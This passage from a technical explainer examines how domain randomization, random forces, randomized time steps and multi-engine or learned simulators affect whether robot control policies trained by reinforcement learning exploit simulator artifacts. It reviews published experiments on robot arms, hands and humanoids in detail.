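The gap is the difference in return between the best possible policy and the candidate. The estimate replaces both returns with averages over n simulators. In expectation, it exceeds the true gap by exactly the simulation optimization bias, which makes it conservative.

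Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), uses this estimate to decide when to stop:

1. Train a candidate policy on a small set of simulators, five at first.
2. Draw new sets of simulators and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. The experiments used 20 references.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
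4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average difference, at the 95 percent level in the experiments. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, enlarge the sets and start again.

If the candidate has overfitted to its own simulators, the references should clearly beat it in theirs. The thresholds were 50 points for a robot that balances a ball on a plate, where a perfect episode would earn about 2,000, and 60 points for a cart that balances a pole, where a perfect episode would earn about 2,500. The final bounds were 46 and 55 points, respectively.

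The test depends on how good the reference policies are. Reinforcement learning may not find the best policy for a set of simulators, and a reference sometimes does worse than the candidate. SPOTA then looks for another reference that does better in that simulator and counts the difference as zero if there is none. If all the references learn the same mediocre behavior as the candidate, the measured gap is small even though a much better policy exists.

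SPOTA's test cannot detect an artifact that every simulator shares, even with perfect training. If exploiting the artifact earns 100 points in every simulator, the best policy scores 100 on any sample and on the full distribution, so the bias is zero even with one sampled simulator. The reference policies learn the same exploit as the candidate, the estimated gap is zero, and SPOTA stops with a policy whose score comes from the artifact.

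Muratore and colleagues state the assumption behind this limit, which is that the training distribution has to cover the real system. If the simulated floor returns extra energy in every draw, no draw matches a real floor, however widely friction, mass and stiffness vary.

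## What experiments with parameter randomization show

In theory, parameter randomization removes tricks that fail in enough of the random draws and leaves tricks that work in every draw. A direct test would be to train one policy with randomization and one without, then run both in an engine with a known artifact and in a copy of the engine without it. If randomization protects against the artifact, only the policy trained without randomization should lose much of its score in the clean copy. The best-known studies of randomization instead measured how often a policy succeeds on a real robot.

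Randomization can improve success on a real robot for reasons unrelated to simulator artifacts. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, trained policies with and without randomization to move the tip of a robot arm to a point 2.5 centimetres above a table. In simulation, both succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. On the real arm, the policy trained without randomization succeeded in 4 of 21 attempts, and the one trained with it succeeded in 13 of 21. An arm that does this task properly touches nothing, so the improvement can't come from removing a contact artifact. More likely, randomizing motor gains, joint friction and timing prepared the policy for a real arm that responds differently from the simulated one.

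### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave as one reason for randomizing that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning tend to exploit a simulator's quirks and produce behavior that is infeasible in the real world. Their task was to push a puck across a table with a seven-jointed arm to within 7 centimetres of a target. They trained the policy in MuJoCo and rewarded it only for having the puck near the target.

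The researchers randomized 95 parameters, many of them over wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient varied from 0.1 to 5. They did little calibration, and the simulated joints followed visibly different paths from the real ones when given the same commands.

The cleanest comparison is between two policies that used the same kind of network, without memory, but only one of which was trained with randomization. In simulators with random parameters, the policy trained with randomization succeeded in 83 percent of attempts and the other in 51 percent. On the real arm, the policy trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts and the other in none of 10. A third policy, which was also trained with randomization but had a memory of earlier observations and actions, succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts on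 the real arm.

Peng and colleagues then trained policies with memory while leaving out one kind of variation at a time, and tested them on the arm.

| What did not vary in training | Successes on the real arm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everything varied) | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Mass of the arm's segments | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Friction of the puck | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| Time between actions | 5 of 17 | 29% |
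| Sensor readings (no noise added) | 3 of 12 | 25% |

The paper's label for the fourth row, "fixed action timestep", refers to the control interval, not the engine's time step h, which was 2 milliseconds. The control interval was 40 milliseconds plus a random delay that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. The fourth row shows the result of removing that delay, so it provides no evidence about integration error.

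The two largest drops came from omitting random delays and sensor noise, neither of which changes how the engine computes contact forces. Random delays could spoil a trick that depends on touching the puck at an exact moment. But a real arm also has delays, so a policy trained without them could fail even if it had not exploited the simulator.

The friction result is more relevant to contact. A policy trained with a single friction coefficient can learn pushes that work only near that value. In this experiment, such a policy succeeded about half as often as the fully randomized one. Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily and changed how it met the table. The fully randomized policy succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about as often as without the chips. This is good evidence that the policy didn't depend on one set of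 contact properties. But real pucks can have more or less friction, so it isn't evidence about motion that no real puck could produce.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

A year later, OpenAI applied the method to a much harder contact problem. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They counted how many targets the hand reached in a row, ending the count when it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

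In "Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation", OpenAI researchers varied the block's size, the masses, friction, joint damping, motor strength, joint limits and gravity. They also added effects that MuJoCo didn't model, such as slack in the tendons that move the fingers, delayed actions and small random forces on the block. To see which variations mattered, they trained five policies with different groups of variation left out and tested each 10 times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect all five policies alike.

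| Left out of training | Average targets in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Random physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| Effects missing from the engine | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 |

Without random physical parameters, the policy never reached more than 7 targets in a row, while the policy trained with the full set of variations had runs of 50, 41, 29 and 27. The effect is large, even with only one trained policy per condition. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it.

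The experiment doesn't show which parameter mattered, because Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped randomizing all the physical parameters at once. They also varied the engine's time step, which was 8 milliseconds plus a random amount that averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds, but they had no policy that differed only in this respect. If this variation prevented the policy from exploiting integration errors, the results don't separate that benefit from the other effects.

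Some failures came from things the randomization didn't include. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand, which the simulated hand didn't have. With a sphere instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations. The researchers suspected this was partly because they hadn't randomized MuJoCo's parameters for rolling.

Changing the task helped too. With the wrist locked, the median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5 under the same randomizations. A difference between two robots' success rates can therefore reflect the task and the hardware as much as the training.

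### Ranges that widen during training

Choosing the ranges by hand had taken OpenAI months. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this work with a procedure they called automatic domain randomization:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand, so that every parameter's range has zero width.
2. In about half of the episodes, pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the other parameters from their ranges as usual.
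3. Once a range end has 240 such episodes, average the number of targets reached.
4. If the average is at least 20, move that end outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inward.

They measured the overall amount of randomization with

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper_i − lower_i)

where d is the number of parameters. Raising e to the power H gives the typical width of a range (the geometric mean), in the procedure's own units. The table uses this to compare the automatic ranges with OpenAI's manual ones on the block task. The widths are minimum estimates, because Akkaya and colleagues could only put an upper bound on the width of the manual ranges.

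| Training | Width relative to manual ranges | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 14 days | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, under 1 day | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, 4 days | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with wider ranges had higher success rates on the real hand, but they also had more training. The three shorter automatic runs are the same policy at different points in its training, and the longest run also used more computers. The fair comparison is between the two 14-day policies, which had equal training time and the same settings apart from the ranges. They scored about the same in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges reached five times as many targets on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues hadn't retuned the manual ranges after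 changing the hand and the simulator, which probably made the difference larger.

The researchers also reran the 2018 policy without retraining it. Its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0 on the real hand, and from 43.4 to 33.8, or 22 percent, in simulation. They attributed the drops to changes in both the hand and the simulator since 2018. A policy trained on a wide distribution of simulations can therefore still depend on details that were the same in all of them. In this case, one such detail may have been how the old simulator coupled the finger joints.

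Modeling the hand more accurately improved performance. On a simplified Rubik's cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand, compared with 14.3 for a policy trained after the researchers added the missing tendons and calibrated the joints.

For the full cube, the policy had to complete 43 flips and face rotations in a row. After two weeks of training, it averaged 1.8 with manual ranges and 3.8 with automatic ranges. After months of training at a larger scale, the best policy averaged 26.8 and completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials. The cube training varied the engine's time step and the softness of MuJoCo's contacts in addition to friction and mass, but Akkaya and colleagues didn't test how much either of the first two contributed.

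Both OpenAI projects used policies with memory, and Akkaya and colleagues showed that the memory stored information about the current simulator. A small separate network could predict from this memory, with over 80 percent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. In simulation, the policy also took about 1.6 seconds less per flip once it had handled the cube for a while. When the researchers randomized the parameters again mid-episode, flips became slower and drops became more frequent until the policy had adjusted.

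This ability helps on a real robot, whose parameters are unknown. A policy would also need it to use a trick only in the parameter draws where the trick works, but Akkaya and colleagues didn't look for such behavior.

### What a widened range measures

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure with a cheaper four-fingered hand and a different engine, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym. They report that their camera-based policies outperformed the best earlier ones on this task, but caution that the different hardware prevents a direct comparison with OpenAI's results. The approach therefore works without MuJoCo's particular contact model.

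The final ranges are informative in themselves. The table gives some of them, as multiples of the default value except in the last row.

| Parameter | Range at the start | Range after training |
|---|---|---|
| Object friction | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Hand friction | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Joint damping | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.43 to 1.6 |
| Object mass | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 (not adjustable) |
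| Probability of a delayed action | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.31 |

A parameter's range widened only when the policy averaged more than 20 targets in a row with the parameter at the edge of that range. The lower limit for object friction was 0.01, so the policy could handle an object whose own surface was almost frictionless. The contact between hand and object is less slippery than that if the engine combines their friction coefficients. If it averages them, for example, and the two are normally equal, the contact keeps about half of its usual friction.

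A widened range is direct evidence that the policy doesn't need one particular value, but it isn't evidence against artifacts that occur across the whole range, because the procedure measures only performance in simulation. If a false contact force helps the hand hold the object at very low friction, the policy passes the test more easily and the range widens further. Handa and colleagues expected the procedure to reach the limits of stable physics for some parameters, and a policy near such a limit could encounter more artifacts than it would with narrow ranges.

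### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis and colleagues asked whether randomizing the parameters is necessary. Besides the reaching task, they had the arm push a puck to a target and tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a target. For each task, they trained one policy with fixed parameters, one with random parameters, and one with fixed parameters plus a small random force, averaging zero, on every joint and object at every time step. A fourth policy trained with random forces, sensor noise and delays.

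The table gives the results on the real arm for policies without memory.

| Training | Reached the point | Pushed the puck to the target | Slid the puck to the target | Puck fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

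Random forces did best at reaching and pushing. Tuning them took only a few hours, while tuning the random parameters, which numbered 31 to 67 depending on the task, took several days. Valassakis and colleagues still concluded that no method was clearly best overall, partly because random forces didn't always earn the highest reward.

The pushing result probably makes parameter randomization look worse at transfer than it is. Even in its own randomized simulators, the policy trained with random parameters pushed the puck to the target only 55 percent of the time, while the policy trained with random forces always succeeded in its own simulators. Much of the difference on the real arm may therefore come from random forces making the training problem easier. The researchers deliberately limited tuning for each task, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's success after months of work on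 a single task.

Peng and colleagues and OpenAI both found that memory helped on the robot, but Valassakis and colleagues found that it usually hurt. With random parameters, for instance, their policy with memory reached the point in 3 of 21 attempts, compared with 13 without memory. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their 6-to-8-second episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn about its surroundings.

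Random forces work without changing any parameter or engine error. They push the robot and the objects slightly off course, so the policy learns behavior that tolerates small disturbances. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to random parameters may come from the same tolerance. Random forces should help against exploits that need an exact position or exact timing, such as landing a foot at a particular point in the engine's time step, but they should do little against a floor that returns extra energy to a foot however it lands.

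### A peg trick that did not transfer

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a recent paper on robot assembly, is one of the few to describe individual behaviors that failed on hardware. The researchers used PhysX to train an arm with a two-fingered gripper to insert a peg, screw in a table leg and fit a drawer. During training, they varied the objects' mass and friction, the controller's gains and the motor delay. They also fitted the simulated joints to the real ones, which reduced the typical error in joint angle from about 7 degrees to under 2.

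The final camera-based policies inserted the peg in 35 of 41 attempts on the real robot, screwed in the leg in 31 of 55 and fitted the drawer in 8 of 52. Behaviors that relied on fine details of contact were hard to transfer to the real robot. Some policies had learned to turn the peg in the gripper by pressing it against the back of the hole. This often failed there, which the researchers attributed to small differences in contact forces.

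Every draw used the same contact solver, collision shapes and time step (1/120 of a second), and the peg's friction varied only by about a factor of two. A push that worked under these conditions could earn full reward in nearly every draw. But the randomization might just have been too narrow. The appendix calls it "extensive", while the conclusion calls it "relatively modest" compared with other projects. The researchers also didn't train a policy without randomization for comparison.

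Pressing a peg against a hole is also possible in reality, so this is not clearly exploitation. Peng and colleagues' policy also relied on delicate contact, pressing on one side of the puck to tip it up before sliding it into place. The peg trick may depend on a false contact force, or it may be a sound idea that needs more precision than the simulator and the robot's controller provide. Replaying it with a shorter time step and a converged solver would help show which is true.

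The gripper is a clearer case of exploitation. Its real fingers contain closed loops of linked parts, which PhysX can't represent for this kind of robot. Modeling the linked parts as free joints made the fingers springy, and a policy could exploit the way they bent. The researchers fixed this by forcing the joints to move together. Randomizing the fingers' stiffness might have made the bending less predictable, but the fingers would still have been springy in every draw.

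The researchers handled other fragile behaviors by selecting among trained policies. Some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing. The researchers trained several policies from different random starting points, added noise to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that this test predicted performance on the real robot well. The method resembles training with random forces, except that they used the noise to choose among finished policies.

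### Penalties alongside randomization

Many projects also change the reward to penalize suspicious motion. Handa and colleagues subtracted points for large actions, sudden changes in the commanded joint positions and fast finger movements. Their stated aim was to moderate the motion, but such penalties also discourage shaking a joint quickly or driving a finger hard into an object, both of which can increase the engine's errors.

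*Emergent Dexterity* used similar penalties and added one for unsafe or physically invalid robot states, which also ended the episode. This penalty had a weight of 100, compared with 1 for success. The researchers also narrowed the range of the wrist joints in simulation, because policies could otherwise exploit extreme rotations that would make the real robot hit its limits and stop.

A penalty can remove a trick that randomization can't. If a trick earns 100 points in every draw and honest behavior earns 60, a penalty of more than 40 points makes honest behavior score higher. However, the designer has to anticipate the trick and find a measurable sign of it. A can that flies off at 20 metres per second is easy to detect, but a foot that gains a quarter of a joule at each landing may not look unusual.

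Penalties also make it harder to credit randomization for a success, since a policy may avoid violent contacts only because they reduce its reward. The puck experiment doesn't have this problem because its reward contained no penalties on motion. The improvement there from 0 of 10 to 8 of 12 came from the random variation in training.

### Which kinds of dependence disappear

The strongest evidence is that randomization makes policies less dependent on particular parameter values. Peng and colleagues' policy trained with fixed parameters did much worse than its randomized counterpart when both ran in simulators with unfamiliar values, and their best policy kept working after the contact under the real puck changed. The hand experiments with widened parameter ranges support the same conclusion. Randomization should also eliminate tricks that work only at one friction coefficient or one mass,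 although none of these experiments followed such a trick through training.

The evidence that randomization prevents tricks that need exact timing or positions is indirect. Random delays, sensor noise and random forces all improved results on real robots, and policies that tolerated noisy actions transferred better. Each of these should also disrupt a precisely timed exploit. But real robots also have delays and disturbances, so the improvements would be expected even if no policy had exploited the simulator.

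None of the experiments shows that varying friction, mass and stiffness removes an artifact present in every random draw of those parameters, such as a contact that creates energy. The springy gripper needed a better model. OpenAI varied the time step, and in the cube project also the softness of contacts, but didn't measure the effect of either separately.

The false contacts in PhysX would make a good test case, because changing a single threshold removes them. An experimenter could use reinforcement learning to train policies in the faulty engine to put the can in the basket, randomizing friction and mass for half of them. Running every policy in both the faulty and the repaired engine would show how much of each score came from the false contacts, and whether randomization had reduced that share.

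## Randomizing the time step, the contact model and the engine itself

An engine's update has the general form

s_new = F(s, u; ξ, h)

where s contains the positions and velocities, u the motor commands, ξ the physical parameters and h the time step. Parameter randomization draws ξ but keeps F and h, so an error built into F occurs in every draw, although its size may vary. The false overlaps in PhysX are an example. The faulty test uses only the edges of a triangle, so friction and mass don't enter it. Randomizing them may change how often the can reaches a bad position, but in that position PhysX reports the same false overlap in every draw.

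Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, call the assumptions that determine how a simulator computes motion its inductive bias. They argue that randomizing parameters produces only a narrow range of behavior around that of one engine. To widen that range, an experimenter can vary the time step h and the contact model's constants, train in several engines at once, or train in a neural network that imitates several engines.

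### Random time steps and contact constants

A random time step makes it harder for a policy to time its movements to the engine's updates. Suppose a foot is 50 millimetres above the floor and moving down at a steady 2 metres per second. At h = 5 milliseconds, it travels 10 millimetres per step. If h varies by up to 10 percent from one episode to the next, the foot can be anywhere from 0 to 10 millimetres deep when the engine first detects the overlap. A policy that doesn't know h can't aim for the depth that yields the most free energy. But from a height of 5 millimetres, the depth is always between 4 and 6 millimetres, so a correction made just before landing could still work, though a policy that acts every 20 milliseconds can rarely make one that late.

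Randomizing the time step does not remove errors that occur at every step size. With explicit Euler, for example, a twitching swimmer would still gain energy whatever step size was sampled, though the rate would vary.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya and colleagues drew the time step from

h = e^(0.6a) · (h₀ + n · e^b)

Here h₀ is the default step and n is the same small random addition as in OpenAI's earlier work on turning a block. Automatic domain randomization set the ranges of a and b. Compared with a = 0, the step is about 35 percent longer at a = 0.5 and about 26 percent shorter at a = −0.5.

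If each action lasts a fixed number of time steps, as in that earlier work, a longer h also lengthens the control interval. Any benefit could then come from the change in action timing, which the puck experiment also varied. To vary h alone, an experimenter can fix the control interval and choose values of h that divide it evenly. A 20-millisecond interval, for example, allows steps of 2, 2.5, 4 or 5 milliseconds.

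For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues also randomized the time constant, damping and impedance of MuJoCo's contacts by multiplying the parameters that set them by random factors of the form e^N, where N is normally distributed. If N has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, 95 percent of the factors lie between about 0.67 and 1.5. Across that range of time constants, the depth to which a resting body sinks varies about fivefold. This could spoil a trick that needs a particular depth or rebound time. But the contacts stay soft in every draw, so an object that creeps out of a grip would still creep.

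The time step and the contact constants also interact, because MuJoCo normally enforces a minimum time constant of 2h. With the default time constant and the random factors above, the minimum would override about 13 percent of draws at h = 8 milliseconds and about two thirds at h = 10.8 milliseconds. At the larger time step, the contacts would vary less than the experimenter intended, and their hardness would depend mostly on the time step.

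### Draws that make the simulation unstable

Two ranges can each be safe and still produce unstable simulators together. For the foot on the springy floor, the stability limit of semi-implicit Euler is

h < 2 · √(m/k)

With a stiffness k of 20,000 newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram foot is stable at a time step of 12 milliseconds. A 0.5-kilogram foot is stable at 8 milliseconds but not at 12, because its limit is 10 milliseconds. If the mass is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 kilograms and the time step uniformly between 5 and 12 milliseconds, about 3 percent of draws are unstable. Even that share could dominate the average reward, so the stability check has to test the parameters in each draw together rather than one at a time.

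Muratore and colleagues suggest using an implicit integrator when the sampled parameters make the dynamics stiff. They also recommend sampling quantities such as mass on a logarithmic scale, because exponentiating the sample always gives a positive number. For the same reason, the factors e^N can't make a contact's time constant negative. According to their review, most randomization methods can't guarantee physically plausible simulators.

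Automatic domain randomization guards against unstable draws only when they lower the score.

Controlled evidence on these methods is missing, since neither of OpenAI's hand projects measured their effect separately. The case for randomizing the numerics therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how it would prevent exploitation.

Akkaya and colleagues had another method for effects that no engine parameter represents. At the start of each episode, they created a small neural network with random weights, which then stayed fixed. It altered the policy's actions according to

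executed action = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · network's action

where α sets the strength of the disturbance. Similar networks pushed on the manipulated object. Because the weights stay fixed, the disturbance can be consistent within an episode, so it doesn't average out as independent random forces do. It still leaves the engine's own errors in place.

### Training in several engines at once

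Training across engines predates deep reinforcement learning in robotics. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, evolved controllers in several physics simulators at once so that the differences between the simulators would make the behavior robust. Muratore and colleagues observed notable differences when they moved a policy trained in the Vortex engine to Bullet, and vice versa. The review lists coordinate representations, solvers, and friction and contact models as typical causes.

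PolySim, presented in October 2025, applies the idea to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. One training run collects episodes from IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis in parallel and updates a single policy. The software first matches the simulators' friction, motor gains, gravity, time step and other settings as closely as it can. The remaining differences come from things such as contact solvers and integrators, so PolySim varies the engine but doesn't deliberately vary the time step.

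Lei and colleagues trained policies to imitate 14 recorded motions, then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which had not been used to train any of them. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body parts exceeded half a metre at any moment. The table gives the success rates.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
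| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The paper's headline result is that success in MuJoCo improved by 52.8 percent over training in IsaacSim alone, meaning percentage points, from 3.6 to 56.4 percent. IsaacSim was the worst of the three single engines for this purpose, and the gain over IsaacGym alone is only 6.4 points. The published rates all fit ten attempts at each motion, or 140 in total. If Lei and colleagues ran the test that way, the difference from IsaacGym is 79 successes against 70, which could easily be due to chance.

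Training in more engines also didn't always help. When tested in MuJoCo, policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did no better than those trained in Genesis alone. In IsaacGym, though, they did much better than policies trained in either engine alone. The benefit seems to depend on which engines are used for training and how closely they resemble the test engine.

IsaacGym and IsaacSim both run on PhysX, yet a policy trained in IsaacSim succeeded in only 14.3 percent of attempts in IsaacGym. Because the two simulators have related contact code, such a large drop suggests that other differences also mattered, perhaps in how they model the motors. The test shows that these policies depended on details of their training simulator, but not whether those details were artifacts.

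Lei and colleagues left parameter randomization out of their main comparison and used it as a baseline for only one motion. Policies trained with random parameters in IsaacGym or in IsaacSim each succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in both engines. Adding Genesis as a third training engine raised the rate to 100 percent. This favors the three-engine mix, but a single motion can't establish how parameter randomization and mixing engines compare in general.

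Training in the engines one after another worked less well. In tests on five motions, it improved success by only 3.5 percent in IsaacSim and 4.9 percent in Genesis when the policy hadn't trained there, and it reduced success in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Parallel training avoids the problem because every update contains episodes from all the engines. One training iteration with all three engines took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for IsaacGym alone.

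All the policies deployed on the real G1 succeeded, but they were also trained with parameter randomization, and the paper reports no single-engine policy for comparison.

Whether randomizing the engine removes an exploit depends on how many of the engines share the artifact. Suppose a trick is worth using only if it works in more than five ninths of the episodes, as in the earlier example, and each of three engines supplies a third of them. Training would then remove a trick that works in only one engine, but not one that works in both PhysX-based simulators, which supply two thirds of the episodes. A policy that can recognize the engine from the robot's motion could also keep a separate trick for each engine.

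### What the PolySim theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. They define the gap of engine i as the largest difference, over all the policies under consideration, between the return in that engine and the return in reality. They then bound it:

gap_i ≤ C · Δ_i

Δ_i is the largest 1-Wasserstein distance, over all states and actions, between the engine's prediction for the next state and the real outcome. This distance measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution of outcomes into another. C is a constant that depends on how sensitive future reward is to the state.

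The proof assumes that the best mixture has a smaller Δ than any single engine, but if the real outcome is certain, a mixture can never be closer to it in a given state than the best engine for that state. Suppose a real foot rebounds at 2 metres per second, while engine A predicts 1 and engine B predicts 3. Choosing between the engines at random gives 1 or 3, never 2, so the mixture is still wrong by 1 metre per second.

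A mixture can still have a smaller worst-case error if the engines fail in different states. Suppose engine A is exact in soft landings and wrong by 10 units in hard ones, and engine B is the reverse. An equal mixture is wrong by 5 units on average in both, so its Δ is 5, compared with 10 for either engine alone. If both engines are wrong by 10 units in hard landings, mixing them does not reduce the error there.

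Even when the assumption holds, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. With C = 1, an engine with Δ = 10 could have an actual gap of 1, while a mixture with Δ = 5 could have a gap of 4. The proof avoids this problem by assuming the bound is tight, meaning that some policies reach it for the engine closest to reality, but nothing in the setup ensures that such policies exist.

The theorem also uses the best possible weights for the engines, which nobody can calculate without knowing the real dynamics. Its mixture draws an engine at every time step, whereas PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one engine throughout an episode. The theorem therefore gives a reason to combine engines with different weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that PolySim's mix is better than the best single engine in it.

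### A continuous range of contact responses

A simulator that interpolates between engines could produce the missing rebound of 2 metres per second. Son, Lee and colleagues built one in *PaletteSim* (November 2026) by training a neural network on about 251,000 simulated trajectories from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim.

PaletteSim first uses equations of motion to calculate how the bodies would move without contact. A neural network then corrects the positions of selected points on the bodies' surfaces to account for contacts and joint limits. One of its inputs is the engine latent z, a pair of numbers that controls the contact response. Each engine has one quadrant of the plane of z values. When the network trains on a trajectory from MuJoCo, for example, it receives a random z from MuJoCo's quadrant.

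After that training, z can take any value. Deep inside a quadrant, the network has learned to imitate a single engine, but near the border between two quadrants it can produce intermediate responses. For policy training, Son and colleagues drew one value of z for each episode from a normal distribution centered on zero.

They fitted z and the physical parameters to recordings to check whether intermediate responses match real motion better. Compared with the best setting that represented a single engine, fitting z freely reduced the prediction error score on held-out data by 20.4 percent for a walking G1 and 8.1 percent for tossed boxes. In one toss, which is weaker evidence than the held-out results, the best of the original engines missed the measured landing point by 7.0 millimetres and the fitted PaletteSim missed it by 0.10 millimetres.

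Son and colleagues then trained one G1 walking policy in PaletteSim and another in MJWarp, with the same reward, network and randomization of physical parameters. On the real robot, both followed the same recorded sequence of speed and turning commands. The PaletteSim policy's path error was 25.9 percent lower, averaged over 16 settings.

This comparison changes the simulator as well as the randomization. The improvement may come from PaletteSim's contact model resembling the real floor more closely, which the fitting results make plausible. A third policy, trained in PaletteSim with the latent z fixed, would show how much randomizing z contributes. Both policies were trained with random physical parameters, so adding those can't explain the improvement.

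PaletteSim also handles long time steps well. In 1,024 simulations with a 20-millisecond update, 95.7 percent of its runs stayed valid, compared with 69.9 percent for MJWarp and 50.2 percent for PhysX with 20-millisecond integration steps. A run counted as valid if all sampled states were finite and stayed within preset limits on pose and speed. On average, bodies in PaletteSim sank less deeply into the terrain. With 1,024 robot scenes running in parallel and each 20-millisecond interval divided into 5-millisecond steps, PaletteSim ran 1.60 times as fast as MJWarp and 3.22 times as fast as PhysX.

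A valid run can still be inaccurate. When reproducing the source engines' robot trajectories, the version of PaletteSim used for policy training misplaced points on the robots' surfaces by an average of 17.5 centimetres over the first 1.2 seconds. In addition, 4.3 percent of the 20-millisecond runs still became invalid. A policy trained by reward might learn to reach the states that cause this.

The network also inherits errors from the engines it learned from. Son and colleagues note that a learned simulator may reproduce an engine's wrong prediction after an impact. Combining four engines helps only where at least one of them is more accurate. None of the four configurations included bending bodies or slack in the motors, so no value of z can represent those effects.

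### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

A neural simulator can also introduce errors that no physics engine has. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026), Singh studied the Robotic World Model, a neural simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Unlike PaletteSim, it uses a network to predict the robot's entire next state. Singh trained policies in several versions of the simulator and tested the policies in a MuJoCo model of the robot.

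In a pilot, a policy trained in the published simulator fell in 10 percent of the physics episodes. Three policies trained in simulators that Singh had rebuilt from a short recording fell in every episode. Yet their returns inside those simulators were 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the policy from the published version. Part of that difference may come from the reward, because the rebuilt versions had no penalty for uncertain predictions. But the simulated episodes were also badly wrong, with at most 0.2 percent ending in a fall.

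This happened largely because the recording contained 200 seconds of trotting and no falls, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. During training, the failed policies reached states and issued commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy did. Singh calls the result model exploitation, in which the policy finds a region where the simulator's errors work in its favor.

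Better predictions of ordinary motion didn't solve the problem. Singh trained 18 modified copies of the published simulator on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo model's physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight control intervals ahead, yet most of the policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A better check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each simulator and measure how well it followed its commands, although all the simulators in this test were closely related.

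The audit covers one robot and one gait, and Singh did not test policies on hardware. The rebuilt simulators had far less training data than the published one. PaletteSim has some protection they lacked, because it calculates free motion from equations and was trained on many robots and controllers. Its policy also walked on a real G1, so that policy can't have depended heavily on motion that was possible only in the network's simulation.

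Training can also randomize the errors of a learned simulator. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) did this with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network so that each draw gives a slightly different simulator. Drawing a new simulator at every step produced better policies in both test environments than drawing one per episode, although the usual advice for friction and mass is to draw once per episode. The paper attributes this result to the policy training on over a thousand times as many simulators.

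The variation helped only if the network had also been trained with dropout. Without dropout training, the average return fell from 933 to 339 in one environment and from 625 to −43 in the other, because switching off parts of the network changed the task.

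## Why randomization makes controllers cautious, and what reduces it

Randomization discourages a simulator exploit by making it fail under some of the sampled parameters. It also discourages legitimate behavior that works well in the robot's actual conditions but poorly in some simulated versions of them. The resulting policy can be conservative, giving up speed or reward in the actual conditions so that it also works in conditions the robot may never encounter.

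### One behavior for every floor

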